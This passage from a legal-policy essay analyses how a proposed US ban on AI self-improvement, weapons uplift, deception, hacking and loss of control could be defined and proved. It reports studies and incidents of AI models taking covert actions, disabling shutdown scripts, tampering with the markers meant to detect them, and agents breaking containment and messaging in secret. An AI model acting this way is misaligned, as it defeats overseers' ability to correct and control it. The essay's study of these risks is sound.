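A definition based on AI-led research would come closer to what worries people about self-improvement, because it would depend on who decides what to try next. Such a definition needs a scale of AI involvement, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has devised one. It runs from AL0, where AI takes no part in a task, through assistance and collaboration to AL4, where AI completes most of the task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. At AL5, AI works entirely on its own.

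According to Isidore, Favaro and Clark of Anthropic used "full recursive self-improvement" to mean a closed loop. Very little ordinary software meets this definition, but a company could avoid meeting it by paying someone to approve whatever the AI proposes. The definition might also apply too late, because a company that can already run the entire loop without people would have to choose not to.

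The word "recursive" is also hard to apply, because a model that helps build one better model has not yet started a chain of improvements. If prosecutors had to show that the better model had built a third, they would have to wait until the third existed. A bill that covered a single round of improvement would let them act sooner, but it would also cover progress that stops after that round.

### Hard cases

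Four common practices show how much depends on the choice of definition.

| Practice | Self-modification | Assisted research | AI-led research | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes training code and people review it | No | Yes | If the AI chose the change | No, if the review is real |
| AI writes training data | If it trains on its own output | Arguable | If the AI also decides what to write | No, if people run the training |
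| AI grades answers in reinforcement learning | If it grades itself | Arguable | No | No, if people run the training |
| A program searches for better model designs | No | If the program counts as AI | Arguable | Arguable |

Suppose an AI model called Heron rewrites part of the program that will train its successor, and an engineer reads the change and accepts it. This is clearly AI-assisted research, but whether Heron led the work depends on who decided that the program needed changing, which nobody could tell from the code alone. The review gives a human real control over the process only if the engineer has time to do it properly. If Heron submits 200 changes in an eight-hour day, one engineer has 2.4 minutes for each. Their process would formally meet a requirement for "human review", but the engineer would catch little beyond obvious mistakes.

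Developers also have models write synthetic data, such as worked mathematics problems, to train other models. If Heron writes a trillion tokens of these for Heron 2, it supplies material but makes no research decisions. Leaving synthetic data out of the ban would be a large omission, because a good set of problems might improve Heron 2 more than any change to its code. But a ban on all synthetic data would be too broad, because the web now contains so much text written by models that a developer training on web pages uses some of it and can't tell exactly how much.

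AI graders are a problem mainly for the self-modification definition. Reinforcement learning can produce millions of answers, too many for people to read, so developers often use a model to score them. When Heron scores its own answers, its scores determine how its weights change, even though engineers wrote the algorithm that changes them. A ban on self-modification could plausibly cover this. That would be unfortunate, because Anthropic has used a similar method since 2022 to train its models to avoid harmful answers.

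Automated search over model designs is older than ChatGPT. In 2016 Google researchers published a system in which one neural network proposed designs for others. The system trained each design, measured its accuracy and used the result to improve the next proposals. No one had to intervene between proposals, so a loosely worded ban on closed loops might have covered it. But people chose the task and the range of possible designs, and decided when to stop. A bill could exclude such searches by applying only to general-purpose models, or only where AI also sets the research goals.

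### How much of the research AI does

Nolan's figure for June, that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, is enough to establish assisted research but is little help in judging whether the research was AI-led. An AI can write that much of the code whether a person specified every function or only said "make training faster".

Anthropic has tried to measure the difference. Its September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the research measure. The company sampled work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, listed about 15,000 model-development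 tasks, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader placed the work on Epoch AI's scale.

Anthropic used this measure to estimate that Claude led 26% of the work in August and less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

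These numbers are more informative than the share of code, but their obvious weakness is that Claude did much of the work it rated. Written records may also overstate AI's share by leaving out some of what people contribute, such as a conversation in which two researchers abandon a bad idea. The increase since February is more reliable, since an error of the same size in both months would have little effect on it. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators, who would monitor these measures among other things.

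Anthropic's oversight figures suggest that its agents get little close human attention. According to IT之家, Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that an automatic system had blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checking, and about 50 of the most urgent go to human reviewers. A company can therefore truthfully say that people supervise its agents even when those people see only a tiny part of what the agents do. These systems look for dangerous behavior, so the figures don't measure how carefully engineers check research results.

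Experiments give some idea of whether models could lead more of the research than they do now. Fist and colleagues divide the necessary skills into software engineering and research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth trying. They find the evidence for engineering stronger. Anthropic's models now significantly outperform people on a task of speeding up model training within a fixed time. For research taste, they cite a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% performance improvement in five to seven days, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar time. This result makes it hard to argue that models can only carry out other people's ideas, although it covers only one problem and two people are too few to represent the profession.

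### How much AI speeds up progress

A ban on a model that can "greatly accelerate" research requires a different measurement. AI might do most of the tasks in a laboratory without speeding up progress much, for instance if the researchers still spent most of their time waiting for training runs to finish.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which took METR's staff 11 weeks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they reviewed data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds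 that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

The public part of the estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

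According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If we simply divide the extra speed in that proportion, then starting from 1.9, AI raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Starting from 1.4, the result is 1.32, and from 1.1 it is only 1.08. A jury might call an increase to 1.72 times the old rate great, but would be unlikely to say the same of an increase to 1.08 times.

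Outsiders can't check most of the assessment's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it. The assessment gives legislators enough reason for concern, but a defendant would demand to see the redacted evidence.

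Public models alone showed weaker signs of a speedup. Fist and colleagues noted that Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speedup as of August, though Epoch reported in November that Anthropic's newest public model had beaten the earlier trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump followed by normal progress could still explain the results for public models, but not once the unreleased models are included.

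Even an exact figure for progress wouldn't settle how much AI accelerates research, because progress depends on more than research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted parts, argues this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve because developers use more training compute and because researchers get more out of each unit of it. If AI speeds up only these efficiency gains, it has to more than double their pace to double the overall rate of progress.

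How much more depends on how much of the earlier progress came from research. Suppose research supplied a fraction *r* of it and compute supplied the rest. To double the total while compute keeps growing at its old rate, research has to go *k* times faster, where

(1 − *r*) + *r* × *k* = 2, so *k* = 1 + 1/*r*.

*k* is 3 if research supplied half of the earlier progress and 2.5 if it supplied two thirds. Those values match Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

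Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so making them twice as productive doesn't double the rate at which they find improvements. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labor and experimental compute matter about equally, so output is proportional to the square root of their product. With compute held fixed, finding improvements two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labor. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, she thinks the required increase in labor may now be about tenfold, though she calls that very uncertain. On this account, the same evidence supports a factor of 2 if "the process of research and development" means improving models, and about 10 if it means the work researchers do.

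The larger number is consistent with Anthropic employees' informal reports of a roughly twelvefold boost, but that is weak evidence for it. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on AI use gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

Controlled trials ought to be more reliable, but they have become hard to run. METR has tried to measure how much faster software developers work with AI than without it. In February, METR (2026) reported that its study was missing many of the tasks on which AI would help most, because developers now expect so much from AI, and was probably missing some of the keenest AI users. Lower pay may also have contributed, since participants earned $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first study. METR concluded that the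 true speedup was probably higher than its estimate. A prosecutor could therefore use such a result, but it would be much less useful to a regulator who wanted to know whether a company had crossed a fixed limit.

Anthropic's safety policy already has a limit of this kind, a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. It applies when the company observes or expects progress in capabilities at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Casar could borrow this wording to define "greatly", though the threshold's recent history shows how hard it would be to use.

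In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor overall. METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought it already had. On November 10, the company said in an amended filing that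 it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

This doesn't necessarily show bad faith, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the range of METR's estimates is far wider than the gap between those two numbers. If a company's executives faced prison at 2.0, the verdict could depend on which tests the analyst included.

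### Which definitions the labs would already breach

Every frontier lab would almost certainly breach a ban on assisted research. Anthropic's own figures show that more than 90% of its research and development is at the level of collaboration or above, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that all the leading labs were "quite focused" on self-improving AI, as Fist and colleagues report. A ban with this definition would stop most of these companies' work as they now do it, which might be what some supporters want.

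If self-modification includes a model scoring its own answers and then training on the scores, labs probably meet the definition routinely. If the model must start the training without being asked, Anthropic's finding that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously suggests that the company does not meet it.

Anthropic would breach a ban on AI-led research if leading a single task were enough. If AI had to lead at least half of the work, Anthropic would not have breached the ban in August, but it could soon. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Todd's forecast deserves little confidence because it uses half a year of data from one company, but even if it is a year too early, Anthropic could reach the limit not long after the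 next Congress passed it.

No frontier lab is known to have closed the loop, but several intend to. Fist and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a goal of a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI might be only one or two years from building the next generation autonomously. A ban on closed loops would therefore not affect current practice, but it would forbid something that at least two companies are openly planning.

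S. 5493 is less clear than any of these definitions. Anthropic's models have the trait it forbids if "automate" is read broadly. Under the narrow reading, METR's evidence supports an argument that the models "greatly" accelerate research, but doesn't prove that they do.

If Casar wants a bill that spares most current work but applies before people stop being involved in the research, it probably has to define recursive self-improvement by the share of a developer's research tasks that AI leads, with the threshold perhaps at half. A company could then lower its share by changing how it counts tasks. Suppose AI leads 26 tasks out of 100. If the company splits each of the other 74 into two, AI leads 26 out of 174, or 15%, although nobody has changed how they work. The law would need a task list that companies don't write themselves, and it would need to weight the tasks, because choosing the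 design of a new model matters more than fixing a typing error.

Fist and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for particular research activities likely to pose severe risks. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power from that activity into safety research or new uses of existing models. They don't propose a ban, but Congress could attach one to the same thresholds. Heron could then fix bugs without limit, but its maker would need permission before letting it design and run the training of Heron 2.

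## Weapons design and loss of control as forbidden capabilities

S. 5493 would forbid several AI capabilities besides automating AI research: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, hacking, modifying the system's own functions and, most likely, escaping human control.

Tests of these traits measure capabilities (what a system can do when someone tries hard to get it to) and dispositions (what it tends to do without being asked). Safeguards such as trained refusals and filters complicate testing because they can block an ability that is still in the weights.

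### Uplift in designing weapons

Uplift depends on what people could do without the model. A novice with a search engine can find a lot of published biology, so a model that only repeats textbook material gives little uplift. To measure uplift, researchers randomly divide people with similar backgrounds into two groups. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the model. They attempt the same task, usually a harmless substitute for the dangerous one, and the difference between their results is the uplift.

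Questioning the model directly is cheaper. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) tested models on practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialties. But a model that knows the answer may still be unable to guide a beginner through a procedure that requires manual skill.

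In a laboratory study by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks resembling the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Of the 77 people with access to AI models, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even that could have been due to chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

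So few people finished that the trial can't rule out substantial uplift. The margin of error on the difference in completion rates is roughly 7.5 percentage points, so the true rate with AI could be about 6 points higher than the rate without it. That would nearly double a novice's chances. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the frontier.

Trials of planning on paper have found much more uplift. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed them.

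The outcome of a case would depend heavily on which kind of trial the court accepted as evidence. The trait in S. 5493 is uplift in *designing* weapons, according to Roll Call, and a design is closer to a written plan than to laboratory work. If any measurable uplift is enough, Anthropic's own trial suggests that a model released in May 2025 already had the trait. If prosecutors must show that a novice could produce a weapon, Active Site's results would help the defense, at least for models of that period.

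It is harder to test whether a model can help design nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and ordinary evaluators can't lawfully have it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US arsenal, has therefore tested Anthropic's models itself. Building a weapon also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which no model can supply, so a model could give real help with the design and still bring a terrorist group hardly any closer to having a weapon.

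### Why the same knowledge serves medicine and defense

Sanders and Casar warned in September that someone had recently used AI to create new viruses, and that this showed AI could help develop weapons that kill tens of millions of people. Sanders's office didn't identify the research. *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models* (King et al., 2025), from the Arc Institute and Stanford University, is one well-known example of such work. The researchers used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, built about 300 of them and found that 16 worked. Viruses of this kind can treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The underlying model's developers had deliberately kept viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data.

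Medical research and weapons research are hard to separate because they often ask the same scientific questions. Vaccine designers have to know which changes to a virus help it evade immunity. Drug companies predict which molecules are poisonous so that they can discard them, and a laboratory developing an antidote to a nerve agent has to understand how the agent works. If a developer removed all of this knowledge from a model, the model would be much less useful to a hospital or an army medical unit.

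Dangerous conversations are somewhat easier to separate from harmless ones than the knowledge behind them is. In 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration built a filter that distinguished worrying questions about nuclear technology from ordinary ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. A student asking how a reactor works and a person trying to build a bomb use many of the same words, but they tend to ask different follow-up questions. Such a filter would not help a developer under S. 5493 if the offense is that the model has the capability at all.

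### Deceiving people

Deceiving someone means deliberately causing them to believe something false, so a model's honest mistakes don't count. The ability to deceive is now commonplace. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then decide which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of human, judges picked it as the person 73% of the time, compared with 36% without that instruction.

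The model had the same weights in both conditions, so on a literal reading it had the capacity to deceive humans in both, even though it did so convincingly only when told how. Almost any model that can write dialogue for a con artist probably has this capacity too. This trait is the least useful of all the traits for identifying dangerous systems, unless a court reads "could lead to" superintelligence as an additional requirement.

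Researchers worry more about deception that nobody requested. To test for it, they give a model a goal and an opportunity to hide something from its developers, then count how often it does so. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that o3 took covert actions, such as withholding information it had been told to pass on, in 13% of runs. After training designed to prevent this, the rate was 0.4%.

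That is a large improvement in disposition, but a rate of 0.4% would still mean 4,000 covert actions in a million such runs. Ordinary use should produce fewer, because the researchers designed the situations to provoke covert actions. Part of the improvement may also have come from the model getting better at recognizing tests. After training, it more often reasoned that someone was evaluating it, and the researchers found that this reasoning made covert actions less likely. The lower rate also does not suggest that o3 had lost the ability to deceive, so the training would not have been a defense to a charge based on capacity.

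### Hacking

Evaluators test a model's hacking ability by measuring how far it gets in attacking a computer network built for the test. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't establish that the model could take over a well-defended company network.

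*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that by August OpenAI could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. Critical is the highest rating in OpenAI's safety framework and means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Failing to rule out a capability gives a cautious company good reason to add safeguards, but prosecutors would need evidence that the model had it.

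Bilge also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that made these assessments. The staff could have continued the work elsewhere in the company, but the report shows that a developer decides who does its testing.

Hacking is the forbidden capability that current models most clearly have. As Reason points out, the sponsors said in September that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers", so their own press release would support a prosecution. Security companies hire people to break into clients' systems, with permission, and then fix the flaws those people find. A ban on models that can hack would take the best tools away from American defenders while foreign attackers kept theirs.

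### Evading shutdown and modifying one's own functions

To test whether models resist being shut down, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems might escape control, gave them a series of math problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut the computer down. The model could accept this, or it could edit or disable the script and continue. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish report more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to.

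Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) doubted that a drive for self-preservation explained the models' interference with shutdown. In *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they argued that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and might have treated the first as more important. When they made it clear that the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped in the models they tested. This is fairly good evidence against a fixed urge to survive. It's less reassuring about control, because people often give unclear instructions, and a model that disables an off switch when it misunderstands them is still dangerous.

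A model that can edit a short script has some capacity to subvert a shutdown command. But whether it could stop a determined company from switching it off depends on what access it has. Models would have a much better chance if they could copy themselves to computers elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute runs controlled tests of the individual steps this would require, such as obtaining computing power, and found that success rates rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. No model actually escaped in these tests.

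Self-modification is less clearly dangerous. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang and colleagues describe a coding agent that repeatedly rewrote its own program, including the tools it used to read and edit files. Its success rate on a set of programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. The weights of the underlying model never changed, so a test that looked only for weight changes would have missed the self-modification. In a side experiment, the researchers rewarded the agent for no longer pretending to have used its tools. One version got a high score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the pretense.

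This experiment supports treating self-modification as a warning sign, as the sponsors' section-by-section summary does, more than it supports a ban. The agent made useful improvements to its own editing tools, as many programmers do every week, but it also tampered with the means of checking it, which is worrying. A rule against changing monitoring or shutdown controls, as Khanna proposes, would separate these two behaviors better than a ban on any system that can modify its own functions.

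### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

In the sponsors' account of the July incident, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break OpenAI's restrictions. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI took almost two weeks to discover the incident.

The incident is strong evidence of capability, since the agents got into a real company's systems. If the sponsors' account is right, it's also evidence of disposition, because agents that coordinate in secret to break restrictions probably haven't just misunderstood them. But the number of agents makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If they were mostly copies of the same model reading each other's messages, one agent's bad idea could have spread to hundreds of others, and a thousand agents would amount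 to far fewer than a thousand independent observations.

The sponsors quote some of the messages, including "We should obey collective" and "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The messages are alarming, but they are weaker evidence than the agents' actions, because models learn from a lot of science fiction and can produce such lines without any lasting loyalty to other agents.

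Containment also failed. A safety exercise should be designed for agents that might misbehave, but this one left them a route to the internet. Better monitoring would have caught tens of thousands of messages in much less than two weeks. To find out how much each failure contributed, OpenAI could rerun the exercise in a sealed copy of the same network and vary the instructions. If the agents kept breaking out after a clear order to stay inside, that would firmly establish their disposition to do so.

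Anthropic's models also got into real systems, in four incidents that the company disclosed between July 30 and September 9. In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that the models had been told during cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download software.

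The clearest failure here was in containment, because people had connected the test to the real world and told the model it wasn't. Mythos 5 was also supposed to be attacking something, so the attack alone is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work. Still, Anthropic didn't blame only the configuration. It judged the behavior misaligned because its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, which makes the models' disposition look less serious than that of the OpenAI agents, if those agents' messages were as secret as the sponsors say.

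Existing law doesn't handle either case well. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. An AI agent isn't legally a person, and an engineer who misconfigured a test didn't intend to break into anything. Under S. 5493, prosecutors could charge the company with possessing a system that can hack, whether or not the engineer intended the break-in. The incident would be evidence of that capability, but the company would already have been guilty before it happened.

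### Why capability, disposition and safeguards differ in law

The traditional law on animals makes a similar distinction. Every large dog can bite, but in many American states an owner is liable without proof of carelessness only if they knew that the particular dog tended to bite. An owner who carelessly leaves a gate open can be liable whatever the dog is usually like. The owner of a tiger is generally liable for the harm it does, even if it had always been gentle and the cage was good. S. 5493 is stricter still, because it would make keeping a forbidden AI system a crime even if the system never hurt anyone.

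There is a reasonable argument for being that strict. A model's dispositions can change with a new prompt or a little more training, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters. If the possible harm is a pandemic, it may be unwise to rely on either dispositions or filters. The drawback is that a law based on capability gives a company no legal reward for making its model safer. A developer that reduced deception to 0.4% of test runs would be in the same legal position as one that hadn't tried to reduce it.

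Anthropic's latest models illustrate this problem. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model released in two forms on November 9. Fable 5.2 is available to the public and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is for organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access.

Suppose the underlying model has the hacking trait. If "system" in S. 5493 means the weights, then Fable and Mythos are both unlawful, regardless of Fable's safeguards. If it means the whole product a customer uses, including the filters, then Fable might be lawful while Mythos was not. A hospital or security firm using Mythos after passing Anthropic's checks would then be deploying an unlawful system, while a stranger using Fable would not be. This reading would help Anthropic little, because it would still possess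 the unfiltered model on its own servers.

Both Reason and Roll Call describe the ban as covering systems that "display" a forbidden trait. If the bill itself uses that word, a defense lawyer could argue that a system does not display an ability that its safeguards always suppress. Prosecutors would answer that each trait is a capacity, and that the system displays it when tested with the safeguards turned off.

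Even on the reading that favors Fable, a court would have to decide how good the safeguards must be. If each dangerous request had an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, a person who tried 200 times would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of succeeding at least once. A company can lower that chance by closing the accounts of people who keep trying. Whether the system still has the capacity then depends on how persistent an attacker the court assumes and how quickly the company notices.

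### Existing weapons crimes

Federal law already punishes people who make the weapons S. 5493 is concerned with. For most of these crimes, prosecutors must prove both what the person did and their intent.

| Existing crime | What the person does | What prosecutors must show about the person's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Develops, makes or possesses a germ or toxin | That it was for use as a weapon |
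| Chemical weapons | Makes, possesses or uses a toxic chemical | That they acted knowingly and not for a permitted purpose |
| Teaching weapon-making | Teaches someone or shares information | That they meant it to serve a violent federal crime, or knew the learner did |
| Atomic weapons | Takes part in making one, or possesses one, without authorization | That they acted knowingly |
| Smallpox virus | Makes or possesses it without authorization | That they acted knowingly |

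The law on biological weapons expressly protects research and other peaceful purposes, so a researcher may keep a dangerous germ to develop a vaccine. A lesser offense covers possession of a germ or toxin of a kind or in an amount that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, and prosecutors can charge it without proving a plan to attack. S. 5493 would apply to a general-purpose model that thousands of vaccine researchers use, and the published accounts of the bill mention no similar protection for peaceful work.

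The chemical weapons law also shows that courts may narrow a very broad definition of a weapon. Prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the doorknob, car and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2014, holding that Congress had not clearly meant the law to reach such a local crime, even though the words seemed to cover it. Judges might read "the capacity to deceive humans" just as narrowly if someone prosecuted the maker of a program that bluffs at poker.

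The existing crime closest to uplift is teaching someone to make a weapon. A chemist who coaches a terrorist is guilty if he knows what the terrorist intends. An AI company that sells the same help to millions of strangers usually doesn't know what any one of them intends, so it would probably not be guilty even if it had skipped every safeguard. Congress could fill that gap without banning the capability itself by making it a crime to release a model without adequate safeguards while knowing that it gives substantial uplift. Such a law would treat Fable 5.2 differently from a copy of the same model without safeguards, and it could let approved researchers use Mythos 5.2.

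The federal smallpox ban is the sponsors' best precedent. Congress made it a crime to possess the virus without federal authorization, for any purpose, because a single escape could be catastrophic. But a laboratory can identify smallpox in a vial by its genetic sequence, and a later test would give the same result. An AI model's capabilities are harder to test for. Active Site needed 153 people and a summer of laboratory work to study one kind of uplift, and the researchers still couldn't say whether the models gave a novice much help.

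## The objection that a ban on results cannot govern training

Active Site tested existing models. A company trying to obey S. 5493 would have a harder job, because before a training run ended, it would need to judge whether the result would be lawful. One objection to outcome rules is that no developer can make that judgment, so a ban on results can't govern training.

### Where the objection comes from

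Nobody appears to have published the whole objection, so the five-step version below is a reconstruction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (Hernández, 2025) comes closest. Hernández, a lawyer who does independent legal research for AI safety projects and wants a ban to work, argued that a law against any AI that leads to human extinction could not apply until after the extinction, when nobody would be left to enforce it. Hernández wanted lawmakers to ban precursor capabilities instead, such as autonomous replication or systematic deception, and to define them as precisely as nuclear treaties define fissile material.

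That criticism largely does not apply to S. 5493, which would ban the ability to destroy humanity, not just the act. The bill also lists precursor traits, though apparently without exact thresholds. *Reason* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they have done.

The part of the objection that rests on how training works comes from sources other than Hernández. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that engineers don't write an AI's behavior by hand. It "emerges from automated training processes" that set as many as trillions of weights. Some opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers take safety measures before training, made a similar point, comparing training to directed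 evolution or to raising a teenager.

Put together, the argument runs:

1. The law forbids a property of a finished system.
2. Developers do not set that property directly. They train for general objectives, and abilities emerge from the training.
3. Only testing reveals the property, after the fact.
4. So nobody can tell during training whether the run is lawful.
5. So the ban either acts too late or deters all large training.

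Someone who accepts all five steps can still favor a ban. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, believe something close to steps 2 to 4. They propose an international limit on the size of training runs because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities.

Vague wording is a separate problem. The pseudonymous writer TsviBT, in *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, asked whether the difficulty of defining AGI would defeat a ban, since the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time. Hernández replied that society can absorb an occasional wrong verdict in a murder case but not a mistake about AGI. Even a perfectly clear definition wouldn't answer the objection about training. If Congress banned any model that completes the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated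 attack in at least 3 of 10 attempts, the rule would be clear, but a developer still couldn't be sure when training began whether its model would break it.

### Laws on properties that nobody chose

Some laws already forbid products with a property that the producer didn't choose and can't see. Federal regulators can treat peanuts as adulterated if they contain more than 20 parts per billion of aflatoxin, a poison that some molds produce. Farmers don't add it, the amount depends largely on heat and drought, and only a laboratory test can measure it. The rule still works because processors test peanuts before selling them and keep lots that exceed the limit off the market. Steps 1 to 3 hold for peanuts, yet the rule doesn't stop people from growing them.

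The comparison with peanuts fails partly because a processor breaks the law by shipping bad peanuts, not by storing them, so it has time to test them first. S. 5493 would forbid developing or possessing a system with a listed trait, so a company could break the law before any test had found the trait. Congress could fix this by allowing a period for testing and reporting.

Redrafting couldn't fix the other difference, which is that an AI system can do harm while its makers are still testing it, whereas contaminated peanuts do no harm in storage. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Testing before release comes too late for a system that could attack or escape during the test. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the first unlawful system is likely to be. A model that gives slightly too much help with nerve agents can sit safely on a server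 until someone deletes it, but a superintelligent one might do harm before then.

### How well developers can predict abilities

The claim that abilities simply emerge is partly right, because the bill would forbid few of the properties that developers can predict best.

Scaling laws are formulas that relate the size of a training run to the accuracy of the resulting model. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

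loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. For Heron, with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the loss is about 1.85. A successor with ten times the compute, split evenly between more weights and more text, would reach about 1.80. It would typically give the correct next token a probability of about 16.5%, up from 15.8%, but nobody could tell from that whether it could break into a company's network. The constants also reflect the methods of 2022, and better methods make them out of date.

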